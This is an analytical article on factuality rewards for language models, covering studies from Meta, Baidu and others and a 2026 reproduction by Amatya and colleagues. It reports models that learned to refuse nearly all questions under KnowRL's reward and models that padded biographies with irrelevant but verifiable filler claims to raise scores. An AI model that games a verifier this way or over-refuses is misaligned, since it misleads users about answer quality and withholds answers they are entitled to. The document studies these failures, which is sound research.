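A company may well use verifier rewards without disclosing it, so a lack of disclosure is not evidence that it doesn't use them. Researchers at Meta and Baidu have published full details of such rewards, but they trained open Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models for their papers, which does not show what either company uses in its products.

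### Why one release cannot be compared with the last

Even if a company disclosed a verifier reward, it could not attribute the whole difference between two products to that reward, because other changes also affect error rates. When OpenAI turned on search for o3, errors in its biographies fell from 24.2% to 5.7% of claims. This 76% reduction required no training and was larger than most of the reductions that companies have announced for new models. Search does not fully explain GPT-5's lead, however, since gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search (3.7%) than o3 did with it.

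The measured improvement from one model to another also depends on how much reasoning effort they use, and Astra's gains were larger at low effort. Its launch page reports each model's best score across all effort levels, which may not come from the level that most users choose.

Model size affects factual accuracy more on some topics than on others. Without search, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, made errors in 7.8% of its claims in biographies, about twice the rate of gpt-5-thinking. On LongFact's questions about concepts, it did slightly better than the larger model (0.9% against 1.1%). A new model that is also larger could therefore make fewer errors about obscure people but hardly change on general topics, with or without a factuality reward.

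New training data can add facts the older model never learned, and ordinary instruction training may raise factuality by itself, as the comparison of Baidu's model with Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen suggested. To isolate the effect of a reward, a company would have to train two copies of one model on the same data, using the reward for only one, and test both with the same search tools, reasoning effort and grader.

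## An independent attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues came close to such a controlled comparison in October 2026, using open models. They work at Factiverse, a Norwegian fact-checking company, and at universities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. They retrained five published methods and tested each one twice, first in conditions as close as possible to those of its original paper and then on a common benchmark. For the common benchmark, they started every method from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same questions and graders. The results in the original papers can't be compared this way because the papers have no base model or test set in common.

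FLAME and FactAlign train offline. The other three methods, Meta's (which the team calls FactGRPO), KnowRL and FAITH, train online. KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions.

### Retrained models and released models

The table shows the main results in the original setups. FLAME's win rate is against ordinary alignment training.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
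| FLAME | FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100, in points | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FAITH | Change in precision from PPO, in points | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Meta's | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Meta's | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |

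FLAME's code and reward models are not public, so the team built substitutes and used a newer judge model. Factuality-aware training still beat ordinary alignment training by 2.6 points of FActScore, about half the published gain. The results did not support the claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness, although the substitutes may partly explain this.

For FactAlign, the team retrained gemma-2b, a small Google model, without the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. Huang and Chen had seen a slight drop when they left those data out. Huang and Chen's released Llama-3-8B model did better, beating its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100 and making 19% fewer unsupported claims.

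The team tested two released models, FactAlign's and KnowRL's. Both showed a gain on the original metric, but the models the team retrained mostly did not. This suggests that the training recipes are incomplete or fragile, more than that the original papers' measurements were faulty. For Meta's method, the team reports only its own training runs.

### Why KnowRL can collapse into refusals

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on short factual questions. They were concerned that a reward for the final answer alone also reinforces invented reasoning whenever the answer happens to be right. Their reward therefore adds three parts:

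- Format: +1 if the output has the required structure, −1 if not.
- Correctness: +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining to answer, −1 for a wrong answer.
- Factuality: the share of atomic claims in the chain of thought that Wikipedia supports, from 0 to 1.

Under the correctness part of the reward, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, where p is the model's probability of being right. A refusal always earns 1, so attempting an answer earns more on average only if p is above two thirds. Amatya and colleagues describe the factuality part as partial credit for wrong answers only. In that case it lowers this threshold somewhat, but only to one half even if the reasoning is flawless. These 7B models are right on about 2% of the SimpleQA questions they attempt. Their training questions come from easier collections, but a threshold of two thirds is still high for models this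 weak.

Whether the model learned this shortcut depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and on the "cold start", a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of answers that were refusals at three points in Amatya and colleagues' runs.

| Learning rate | Cold start | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
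| 0.00001 (paper) | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.00001 (paper) | No | 7.2 | 33.7 | 96.8 |
| 0.00001, with a bug fixed | No | 7.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| 0.0001 (released code) | Yes | 0.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| 0.0001 (released code) | No | 65.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The bug was in the released code, which dropped the opening reasoning tag before checking facts. As a result, the checker found 5.3 facts per response instead of 11.8. Fixing the bug did not prevent the collapse.

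Only the run with both the cold start and the lower learning rate kept answering, even though refusing would have earned a higher reward. Its average reward settled at about −0.64, whereas a policy that refused every question would earn at least 0, even if it always got the format wrong. A likely reason is that the cold start had made refusals rare. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and with refusals at 0.2%, almost no group of responses contained one. This run lasted 150 steps, and in a longer run the policy might have learned to refuse too.

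The released KnowRL model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy still rose because the metric excludes refused questions, and two out of 35 is a higher share than nine out of 449. Ren and colleagues report a smaller change in the same direction on 300 questions. Refusals rose from 20% to 41% and wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, which leaves about five correct answers both before and after. A refusal is better for a user than a wrong answer, but training did not increase the number of correct answers.

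Ren and colleagues also tried giving refusals −1, the same as wrong answers. The refusal rate then ended at 20%, where it had started, and they concluded that a positive reward for refusing is essential. But the two rewards they tried for refusing are far apart. With a reward of 0, answering would have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above one third. That might discourage wild guesses without making refusing the best policy for most questions.

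### FAITH and its one-word answers

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tried to tell the model in words how well it knows a subject. Before training, the model answers each question six times. If at least one answer is correct, it "has knowledge", and if all six mean the same thing, it is "honest". The combinations give four states, and the system writes the state into the prompt as plain text. PPO then uses the reward

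$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer is correct}] + u(\text{state})$$

where the first term is 1 or 0 and u is +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state.

The second term, u, depends on the question's state, which is fixed before the policy answers. It therefore adds the same amount to every possible answer to a given prompt and gives the policy no reason to prefer one over another. PPO's second network, which predicts the expected reward for a prompt, can learn to subtract it. Dong and colleagues nevertheless credit this term with making the reward more informative than a plain check for correctness. The formula also gives a refusal the same reward as a wrong answer. This is consistent with Amatya and colleagues' run, in which the model practically never refused, although the system had classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

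Reinforcement learning added little even in the original study. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary supervised training gave a precision of 61.5% on questions the model was judged to know. Supervised training with the states in the prompt gave 72.3%, PPO raised this to 73.8%, and a separate model that corrects answers using retrieved passages raised it to 74.3%. The reproduction, which left out the correcting model and used about a tenth of the original PPO training, found an average gain from PPO of 0.3 points over four datasets. Precision fell on one dataset and barely changed on another.

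After FAITH training, the average response to a request for a biography fell from 274 words to three. The drop happened in the supervised stage, where the target answers are a few words long, and PPO did not change it. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because the FAITH paper presents FAITH as a general method for factuality. However, the paper's formal problem statement covers only short answers to factual questions, so the result is stronger evidence of where the method applies than of whether it works there.

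### Meta's method with a tenth of the training

The team trained a model with Meta's method for 400 steps, about 11% of the roughly 3,700 it attributes to the original run. It used the supervised data Meta released, Meta's learning rate, and 3,706 of the 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning, with four answers per question. It trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, rather than updating the whole model. The run fit on two GPUs.

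The reward barely changed during training, with averages over successive blocks of 80 steps of 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718, while single batches fluctuated by up to 0.9. Before the evaluation, the team had predicted a gain far below the published one. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, but the number of supported claims fell on both, whereas Meta had reported a rise.

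This first run left out the reward's relevance term by mistake. The team repeated it with the term included and tested the second model on the common benchmark. The next table compares that model's precision with Meta's published figures at each stage. The baselines differ partly because the two groups used different sets of biography prompts.

| Stage | Biography, Meta | Biography, reproduction | AlpacaFact, Meta | AlpacaFact, reproduction |
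|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.9% | 35.1% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| After supervised training | 36.5% | 35.3% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 34.2% | 79.7% | 62.4% |

About half of Meta's gain on each benchmark came from the supervised stage, and the reproduction did not show that gain either. Too little reinforcement learning cannot explain this, because the supervised stage comes first and in the reproduction it used Meta's own 3,000 examples.

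One possible cause is how the team prompted the model in the test. During the 400 training steps, every response had the required format, with the thinking and the answer in separate tagged parts. In the evaluation, only 83% of biographies and 60% of AlpacaFact responses had that format. For the common benchmark, the team gave each model only the question, so the training prompts may have contained instructions that the test prompts lacked. If so, the model often answered without the kind of reasoning it had learned, and the test would understate what either stage had taught it.

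### The common benchmark

The long-form part of the common benchmark has 495 biography requests and 253 AlpacaFact instructions. VeriScore checks the claims, and in a second round a language model also removes supported claims that do not address the request. The table gives precision and supported claims from the first round and F1@K (the "relevant F1") from the second. K is 20 for biographies and 19 for AlpacaFact.

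| Method | Biography: supported claims | Precision | Relevant F1 | AlpacaFact: supported claims | Precision | Relevant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 19.9 | 0.618 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.324 | 18.2 | 0.621 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.326 | 18.1 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.291 | 20.8 | 0.582 | 0.500 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.036 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.012 |
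| Meta's | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 17.6 | 0.624 | 0.489 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's higher precision on biographies after the relevance filter, which is an artifact of its answers containing less than one claim on average. The other was a 0.017 gain in relevant F1 on biographies for Meta's method. That gain depends on the choice of K, which is supposed to be the median number of claims across the tested models. Adding the second Meta run to the pool would have raised K from 20 to 23, and at 23 the gain is no longer significant.

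KnowRL's precision on biographies was significantly worse than the untrained model's. The correctness and factuality terms in its reward need a reference answer and a matching Wikipedia page, which open requests don't provide. On short questions, none of the five methods brought a significant improvement. Two of them, Meta's and FAITH's, lost much of their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

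Amatya and colleagues also conclude that online and offline training perform alike, but their data are too weak to support this. Hardly any of the methods had a measurable positive effect, and a comparison of five near-zero effects can't show which kind of training works better. In Meta's and Baidu's experiments, with fuller training, the same reward often produced larger gains in online training than in offline training.

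### Filler claims

Meta's team had already described an answer about Leon Wildes that was full of filler claims, which are supported but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues found several more such answers in their first run. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore accepted these claims, and the factuality term was 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and when asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it gave the etymology of his name (0.75).

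The relevance term, worth at most 0.1, is too small to correct this. In the second run, the judge preferred the trained model's answers about a third of the time, so the term contributed 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, whether or not it included the relevance term.

Filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers of every method except FAITH. The team's own counts give limited support to its claim that this is reward hacking by Meta's method in particular. Of the methods that write full biographies, Meta's had filler claims in the smallest share, 36%. The relevance filter removed 1.1 supported claims per biography from its answers and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On AlpacaFact, it removed more from Meta's answers (4.4) than from the untrained model's (4.0). Filler clearly raises the reward, but it is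 doubtful that 400 steps taught the model to write more of it, especially with so flat a reward.

VeriScore inflates scores in other ways too. It counted bare song titles in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith as supported claims. For Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it twice credited the claim that she was a community leader, once with "a" and once with "an".

### Evidence, extraction and a human audit

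Changing the evidence source affected the scores far more than any method that still produced full answers. When the team checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained model. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Many of the others are presumably true but missing from the article, which has been a problem with FActScore from the start.

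Using Wikipedia as the evidence also moved Meta's method from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. Along with the 0.017, this suggests that the short run may have improved biographies slightly.

Other parts of the measurement were unstable too. When VeriScore extracted claims from the same answers twice, it produced identical lists less than half the time. The untrained model's F1@K on biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as K rose from 5 to 29. FAITH's precision on AlpacaFact was 0.10 when answers without claims were counted as zero and 0.78 when they were left out.

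To find out how often the verifier, VeriScore, is wrong, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They drew 50 claims from each trained model and 50 from the untrained one, balanced between accepted and rejected and between relevant and irrelevant. The two researchers agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, so the task is hard for people too. VeriScore matched their label on 84% of the claims they agreed on. They judged 24 of the 300 not to be claims at all.

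VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, the model's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. Even 57% could be too low, because the annotators judged only whether the search results supported a claim, so a true claim that the results didn't confirm still counted as unsupported.

The relevance filter was also too strict. It was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Song and colleagues had found the same fault in SAFE's check. The real loss of precision from filler is therefore smaller than the 4 to 15 points measured with the filter.

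### How much the failed reproduction counts against Meta's method

Amatya and colleagues say their original-protocol run shows only what the method can achieve with a tenth of the training budget. A rough calculation supports them. Meta's reinforcement learning added about 10 points of precision on both biographies and AlpacaFact. If the gain builds up evenly, 11% of the training would add about one point. The team's two runs, with and without the relevance term, differed by 1.8 points on biographies. With only one run per version, the team could not have distinguished a one-point gain from noise, even if Meta's results are correct.

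The gain may not build up evenly, though. Chen and colleagues found that their model's answers lengthened mostly early in training. A run that covers the first tenth of training should show some of that lengthening, but the reproduction's answers contained fewer supported claims than the untrained model's.

The adapter may have further limited how much the model learned. The team kept the learning rate Meta had chosen for updating all the weights, but adapters usually need a higher one. The team's KnowRL runs also trained adapters, at ten or a hundred times that rate, and most of those runs changed the model's behavior completely. The updates may also have been noisier than Meta's. Meta's paper gives a batch size of 1 on 32 training GPUs. If this means one question per GPU, each of Meta's updates averaged over 32 questions, while the reproduction apparently used one question per update.

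Other groups have trained with a VeriScore reward, with conflicting results. Chen, Asai and colleagues used one as a baseline for Binary RAR, and it cut long-form hallucination rates by about 20 points on both of their Qwen3 models. This is the best evidence from outside Meta that rewarding precision works, because the group had no reason to make a rival method look good and graded the answers with different models. It confirms only the accuracy gain, since the 8B model's chat quality dropped.

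The results of the reruns in *Only Say What You Know* are closer to those of the failed reproduction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model Meta used, F1@K on biographies rose from 48.2% to 55.0%, but average precision over the five benchmarks did not change. The preparatory reasoning stage may explain the rise in recall. The two smaller Qwen3 models did not improve even in average F1@K.

These results suggest that Meta's accuracy gain is probably real, but they also show that the published formula is not enough to reproduce it. The missing gain from the supervised stage is the most troubling result, but also the easiest to investigate, because Meta has released the 3,000 examples and training on them doesn't require a verifier, web search or a GPU cluster. If Meta's figures hold, that stage alone should raise precision by about ten points.

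## How gains differ by reward and by model size

The reward formula determines which changes to an answer raise the score, but it does not alone determine what a model learns, since Meta's run and the failed reproduction used nearly the same formula. The easiest way to compare the rewards is to ask when adding one more claim raises the expected score, given a probability p that the claim is supported.

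### When one more claim pays

Take Meta's precision term, S/(T+1). A new claim raises T by one and S by p on average, so it pays if

$$\frac{S+p}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

This is the break-even point already described for Meta's reward, 0.77 when S = 20 and T = 25.

The detail term, λ log(1+S), adds λp log((S+2)/(S+1)) to the expected reward. For the same answer with λ = 0.1, this is about 0.0047p, which lowers the threshold to 0.68. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.76, so the term has little effect.

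The threshold also changes during training. Based on the average counts that Chen and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 0.50 before training to 0.73 after training on precision alone. A claim with a 60% chance of being supported would therefore have raised the score at the start and lowered it at the end.

An all-or-nothing reward has no such threshold. Each extra independent claim multiplies the answer's chance of passing by that claim's own chance of passing, so any uncertain claim lowers the expected reward. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, five claims will all pass 59% of the time, and ten will all pass 35% of the time. In Binary RAR, a claim passes as long as the retrieved pages do not contradict it.

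To see how much these incentives differ, suppose a model can list facts about a subject in order of confidence. The first has a 98% chance of being supported, the second 96%, and so on, falling by two points each time. If the model estimated these chances accurately and maximized only the reward, it would stop at the following points.

| Reward | A new claim pays if p is above | Claims written | Supported, on average |
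|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Never pays | 0 | 0 |
| S/T | Current precision | 1 | 1.0 |
| S/(T+1) | Current score | 9 | 8.1 |
| S/(T+1) + 0.1 log(1+S) | Slightly less than the current score | 14 | 11.9 |
| Liu and Wang's sum, with ε = 0.6 | 0.60 | 19 | 15.2 |
| RLFH with Qwen's values, one relevant claim per sentence | 0.43 | 28 | 19.9 |

The 1 in Meta's denominator makes the difference between one claim and nine here, but it matters much less in a long answer. At 80% precision, going from 25 claims to 50 raises the score by only 1.5 points.

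### What counters the pull towards silence

Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty. The formula for the ideal policy suggests that the penalty's weight β should hardly matter at the values used, but that formula assumes a policy that can tell which answers will pass. A real policy knows at best the odds. Suppose the starting model includes a certain claim in a share a of its answers, and the rest of the answer passes with probability q. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and penalty then keeps the claim more often than not if

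$$q(1-p) < \beta \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With a = 0.95 and q = 0.6, the claim stays in the answer if its risk of contradiction is below 0.5% at β = 0.001, or below 1.5% at β = 0.003. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly halves both limits. The penalty therefore protects only very safe claims, but a threefold change in β could determine whether many of them are kept. This may partly explain why β = 0.001 produced short, empty answers in the test by Chen, Asai and colleagues and β = 0.003 did not.

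Meta's relevance judge discourages changing the subject more than it discourages brevity. In the answer with 20 of 25 claims supported, deleting a claim that has a 50% chance of being supported raises the precision term by 0.011. The judge's approval is worth 0.1, so deletion still raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of approval by more than 11 percentage points. Omitting one detail will rarely do that, but giving an evasive answer might.

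In an early round of Liu and Wang's training, the reward was the sum of a yes-or-no verdict on relevance, the share of claims that can be checked, and the share that match the model's reasoning. Relevance can supply a third of the maximum reward, compared with about a tenth in Meta's formula. However, none of the three parts rewards making more claims.

A checklist rewards a model for adding claims, but only those on the checklist. In the worked example for Baidu's KLCF, a checklist fact was worth adding if it had a 56% chance of being right, while any other claim needed a 90% chance. This incentive was enough to keep the model from saying nothing, even without a KL penalty. When Li and colleagues trained the 14B base model, the share of checklist facts covered by its answers rose from about 0.4 to 0.75.

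Adding a reward for the number of claims to a FActScore reward raised the distilled 14B model's LongFact recall to 0.652, so a plain count recovers nearly as much detail as the checklist (0.668). Precision, however, ended slightly below the untrained model's. GPT-4.1 preferred the count-rewarded answers to the untrained model's 70% of the time, less often than it preferred KLCF's. KLCF's remaining advantage must come from which claims it rewards or how it judges them.

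### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

The calculation predicts that the all-or-nothing reward will shorten answers, and Qwen3-8B's biographies did lose more than half of their claims. It also predicts the loss of many correct claims, since the model cannot be certain of them either, but the number of correct claims barely changed. The KL penalty and the verifier's tolerance of unconfirmed claims probably both helped preserve them. GRPO also gets no reward signal from a group in which every answer passes, and if 95% of answers pass, that is true of about two thirds of groups of eight.

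Results from precision rewards fit the prediction less well. Meta's precision-only run removed many unsupported claims, as expected, but it also increased the number of supported ones, so the policy must have done more than delete doubtful claims.

The calculation treats p as given, but a policy can also produce claims with a higher p. In the answer with 20 of 25 claims supported, replacing a claim at p = 0.5 with one at p = 0.95 raises the score by 0.017, compared with 0.011 for deleting the weaker claim. Adding a claim at p = 0.95 without removing any raises it by 0.007. A policy can add safe, general statements nearly without limit, so a precision reward can make answers longer as well as shorter.

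In KLCF's experiments, the FActScore reward lowered the 14B base model's recall on LongWiki from 0.661 to 0.532, or from about 21 supported claims to 17, but raised it slightly on LongFact and Factory. The truthfulness reward alone had the same pattern, with a larger drop on LongWiki. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference between benchmarks, because Factory's questions are harder than LongWiki's, judging by the same model's lower precision on them. Recall may have dropped on LongWiki because its questions, which a model wrote from particular Wikipedia pages, leave less room for safe general statements.

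Li and colleagues also tested a version of the truthfulness reward that scores only claims outside the checklist and gives the maximum score if there are none, so extra claims can only lower that term. As expected under this incentive, recall fell slightly, from 0.776 to 0.751 on LongFact and from 0.681 to 0.643 on LongWiki. They attribute the drop to gaps in the checklist, but the change in incentive could also have caused it.

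The reward thresholds for RLFH's two models do not predict which model cut more claims. Llama's threshold was higher than Qwen's (0.59 against 0.43), so Llama should have cut more, but Wen and colleagues report that, on biographies, Qwen lost 16% of its correct claims and Llama lost 2%. Llama's KL penalty was five times as strong, which would limit such cuts, and Qwen also began refusing many more prompts. The threshold describes the behavior a reward favors, but how far the policy moves toward it depends on the KL penalty, the learning rate and the length of training.

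### The studies side by side

The table covers online training with factuality rewards on long answers. RLFH, Meta, Binary RAR and KLCF are the original studies. "Rerun" refers to the baselines in *Only Say What You Know*, shown for two of its five models. "Reproduction" refers to the second, complete version of Meta's reward that Amatya and colleagues trained. The top row is the 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, whose reward model judged claims without looking anything up. Precision and win rates are percentages, and a dash means that the study gives no comparable figure.

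| Study | Model | Reward | Test | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Llama-2-7B | Conservative reward model | Biographies | 47 → 64 | At least as many | – |
| RLFH | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Per claim, self-judged | Biography | 46.7 → 52.3 | 20.9 → 17.5 | – |
| RLFH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Per claim, self-judged | Biography | 48.7 → 55.8 | 17.6 → 17.3 | – |
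| Meta | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision and relevance | Six benchmarks | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Binary RAR | Qwen3-4B | VeriScore precision | Biography | 18.1 → 38.9 | – | – |
| Binary RAR | Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | Biography | 18.1 → 53.5 | – | – |
| Binary RAR | Qwen3-8B | VeriScore precision | Biography | 23.8 → 48.3 | – | – |
| Binary RAR | Qwen3-8B | All-or-nothing | Biography | 23.8 → 54.2 | 8.8 → 8.6 | – |
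| KLCF | Qwen2.5-7B base | Checklist and truthfulness | LongFact | 60.0 → 67.5 | 33 → 46 | 94.8 |
| KLCF | Qwen2.5-14B base | Checklist and truthfulness | LongFact | 68.5 → 70.4 | 39 → 50 | 94.6 |
| KLCF | Qwen2.5-32B base | Checklist and truthfulness | LongFact | 69.1 → 74.7 | 34 → 50 | 96.2 |
| KLCF | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Checklist and truthfulness | LongFact | 78.8 → 80.8 | 26 → 44 | 97.6 |
| KLCF | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Checklist and truthfulness | LongFact | 76.0 → 78.3 | 26 → 43 | 79.3 |
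| KLCF | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | FActScore | LongFact | 76.0 → 78.0 | 26 → 26 | 29.6 |
| KLCF | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | FActScore and number of claims | LongFact | 76.0 → 75.7 | 26 → 42 | 70.3 |
| Rerun | Qwen3-8B | Meta's three terms | Five benchmarks | 60.2 → 60.3 | – | – |
| Rerun | Qwen3-8B | All-or-nothing | Five benchmarks | 60.2 → 62.7 | – | – |
| Rerun | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's three terms | Five benchmarks | 62.9 → 63.0 | – | – |
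| Rerun | Llama-3.1-8B | All-or-nothing | Five benchmarks | 62.9 → 62.6 | – | – |
| Reproduction | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision and relevance | Biography | 35.1 → 34.2 | 12.0 → 10.1 | – |

The claim counts for KLCF are recall multiplied by 64. They are minimums, because recall ignores any supported claims beyond the 64th.

Gains from different studies shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the studies measure precision differently. They use different evidence, different verifier models and biographies of partly different people, and they treat refusals differently. Before any factuality training, Llama-3.1-8B's precision on biographies is 26% in Meta's study, 35% in the reproduction, 41% in the rerun, 46% in Liu and Wang's paper and 49% in the RLFH study. That 23-point spread is as large as Meta's average gain.

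The fairest comparisons are between rows with the same study, model and test. As far as the paper describes, the three rows for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B differ only in the reward, which had a large effect on detail and a small one on LongFact precision. The two rewards on each Qwen3 model in the Binary RAR study also share a grader, but the VeriScore runs stopped earlier. In the rerun, both rewards barely changed precision, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

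KLCF's win rates can't be compared with Meta's because the judges differ (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) and three of KLCF's opponents are raw base models that gave short answers. Liu and Wang scored the trained and starting models in different ways, so the table omits their results.

### Do gains shrink as models grow?

A larger model could gain more or less than a smaller one, because it knows more true facts it could state but makes fewer errors to remove. The reward affects which matters more. In the made-up example, suppose a larger model's confidence falls by one point per claim instead of two, so that it knows twice as much. Under the precision reward S/(T+1), the best number of claims rises only from 9 to 13, because the threshold rises with the answer's quality. Under a fixed threshold of 60%, it doubles from 19 to 39. A precision reward would therefore leave more of a large model's knowledge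 unused.

The Binary RAR study, which trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, offers the clearest comparison of two model sizes. Averaged over its two long-form benchmarks, the all-or-nothing reward lowered the hallucination rate by 28.5 points on the 4B model and 24.4 on the 8B model. The VeriScore reward lowered it by 19.3 points on the 4B model and 21.3 on the 8B model. Which model improved more depended on the reward, so these runs don't show a general effect of size.

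Under Binary RAR, the 4B model also had a stronger KL penalty than the 8B model, which further complicates the comparison. It may have caught up by making fewer claims, but the paper gives before-and-after claim counts only for the 8B model.

KLCF covers a wider range. Each cell below is the gain over the base model of that size, in percentage points.

| Measure | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
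| FActScore | +18.4 | +14.4 | +19.3 |
| LongWiki precision | +12.8 | +11.7 | +7.9 |
| LongWiki recall at 32 | +10.4 | +2.0 | +14.8 |
| LongFact precision | +7.5 | +1.9 | +5.6 |
| LongFact recall at 64 | +20.2 | +16.2 | +25.3 |
| Factory precision | +3.4 | +4.8 | +11.6 |
| Factory recall at 64 | +5.5 | +5.7 | +7.3 |

The 32B model has the largest gain on five of the seven measures, and the 14B model has the smallest on four. LongWiki precision is the only measure where the gain shrinks with each increase in model size.

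The 14B model's modest gains are probably due more to its starting point, which was higher than the 32B model's on biographies and on LongFact recall. A raw model that handles the prompt badly can improve more from any training that teaches it to answer well, regardless of how much it knows.

In Li and colleagues' training data, about 6.0% of the 7B base model's claims contradicted Wikipedia, compared with 3.8% for the 14B model and 3.6% for the 32B model. Training therefore had more error to remove in the 7B model than in the two larger models, which started with similar error rates.

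Gains do not shrink with model size in the reruns in *Only Say What You Know* either. On the Qwen3 models, the change in average F1@K under both rewards rises with size, from a loss of less than a point at 4B to a gain of one or two points at 14B, but these changes are small enough to be noise. Gains from the paper's own method of labeled reasoning rise more clearly, from 2.6 points at 4B to 3.5 at 8B and 5.6 at 14B. Its Llama models also gained more at 8B (10.3 points) than at 3B (8.6). The paper reports that smaller models often struggle to judge how reliable their own reasoning is, which would explain why a method that depends on those judgments works better on larger models.

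Nothing in these comparisons suggests that the gains disappear between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The evidence is limited, though, because the studies generally report one set of results per size and sometimes changed settings such as the KL penalty along with the model.

The published controlled runs of online training examined here use models with at most 32 billion parameters. Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME with 70-billion-parameter models, but FLAME trains offline, so its gain is weak evidence about online rewards at that size. The companies' released models may be much larger, but their reports do not isolate the effect of a factuality reward.

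## What carries over to other questions and other abilities

Meta's study has the widest test of whether a factuality reward improves more than the kind of answer a model practiced in training. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general questions written by another model, then tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows precision at each stage, the number of supported claims before and after the full training, and win rates against the starting model.

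| Benchmark | Before | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning | Total gain (points) | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 75.1% | 79.4% | 19.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 62.1% | 70.3% | 22.0 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 70.1% | 79.7% | 19.5 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 36.5% | 47.1% | 21.2 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
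| Factory (hard part) | 22.2% | 26.6% | 54.8% | 32.6 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench (hard part) | 53.3% | 65.1% | 77.1% | 23.8 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on every benchmark. LongFact is the closest to the training data, because the model that wrote the training questions was given LongFact questions as examples. Its gain was still the smallest, though it also had less room to improve than most of the others. In relative terms, the hallucination rate fell by about 50% on LongFact, AlpacaFact and FactBench, a little over 40% on FAVA and Factory, and only 29% on biographies, the usual test.

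The large gain on Factory is suspicious. Almost all of it came from reinforcement learning, during which the number of supported claims rose from 7 to 20 per answer. The model had no search tool, so it is unlikely to have recalled 13 more specific facts about questions chosen for their difficulty. The extra claims are more likely to be general statements, and the answers' win rate with GPT-4o as judge fell from 54.9% to 47.1% in the same stage. The offline DPO model had a similar jump in precision and claims on Factory, with a win rate of only 30.1%. Leaving Factory out lowers the average gain only from 23.1 to 21.2 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

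### Training on biographies alone

Most other online studies also train on open questions and then test on biographies. Wen and colleagues trained RLFH on HotpotQA, Binary RAR's prompts came from chatbot conversations, and Baidu used many questions from Reddit. The offline study *Mask-DPO* (2025) has the same design, with 8,046 questions for training and 183 biographies for testing on unfamiliar material.

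There is much less evidence in the opposite direction. Kang and colleagues trained online on biographies and on plots, but reported results only for the kinds of text they had trained on. Lin and colleagues' pilot study used biographies for both training and testing. Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to biographies and to questions about medical conditions. With Llama-2, it raised the share of correct claims from 70% with ordinary supervised training to 90% in biographies, and from 64% to 78% in medical answers. The recipe therefore works on both subjects, but they did not train a model on one subject and test it on the other.

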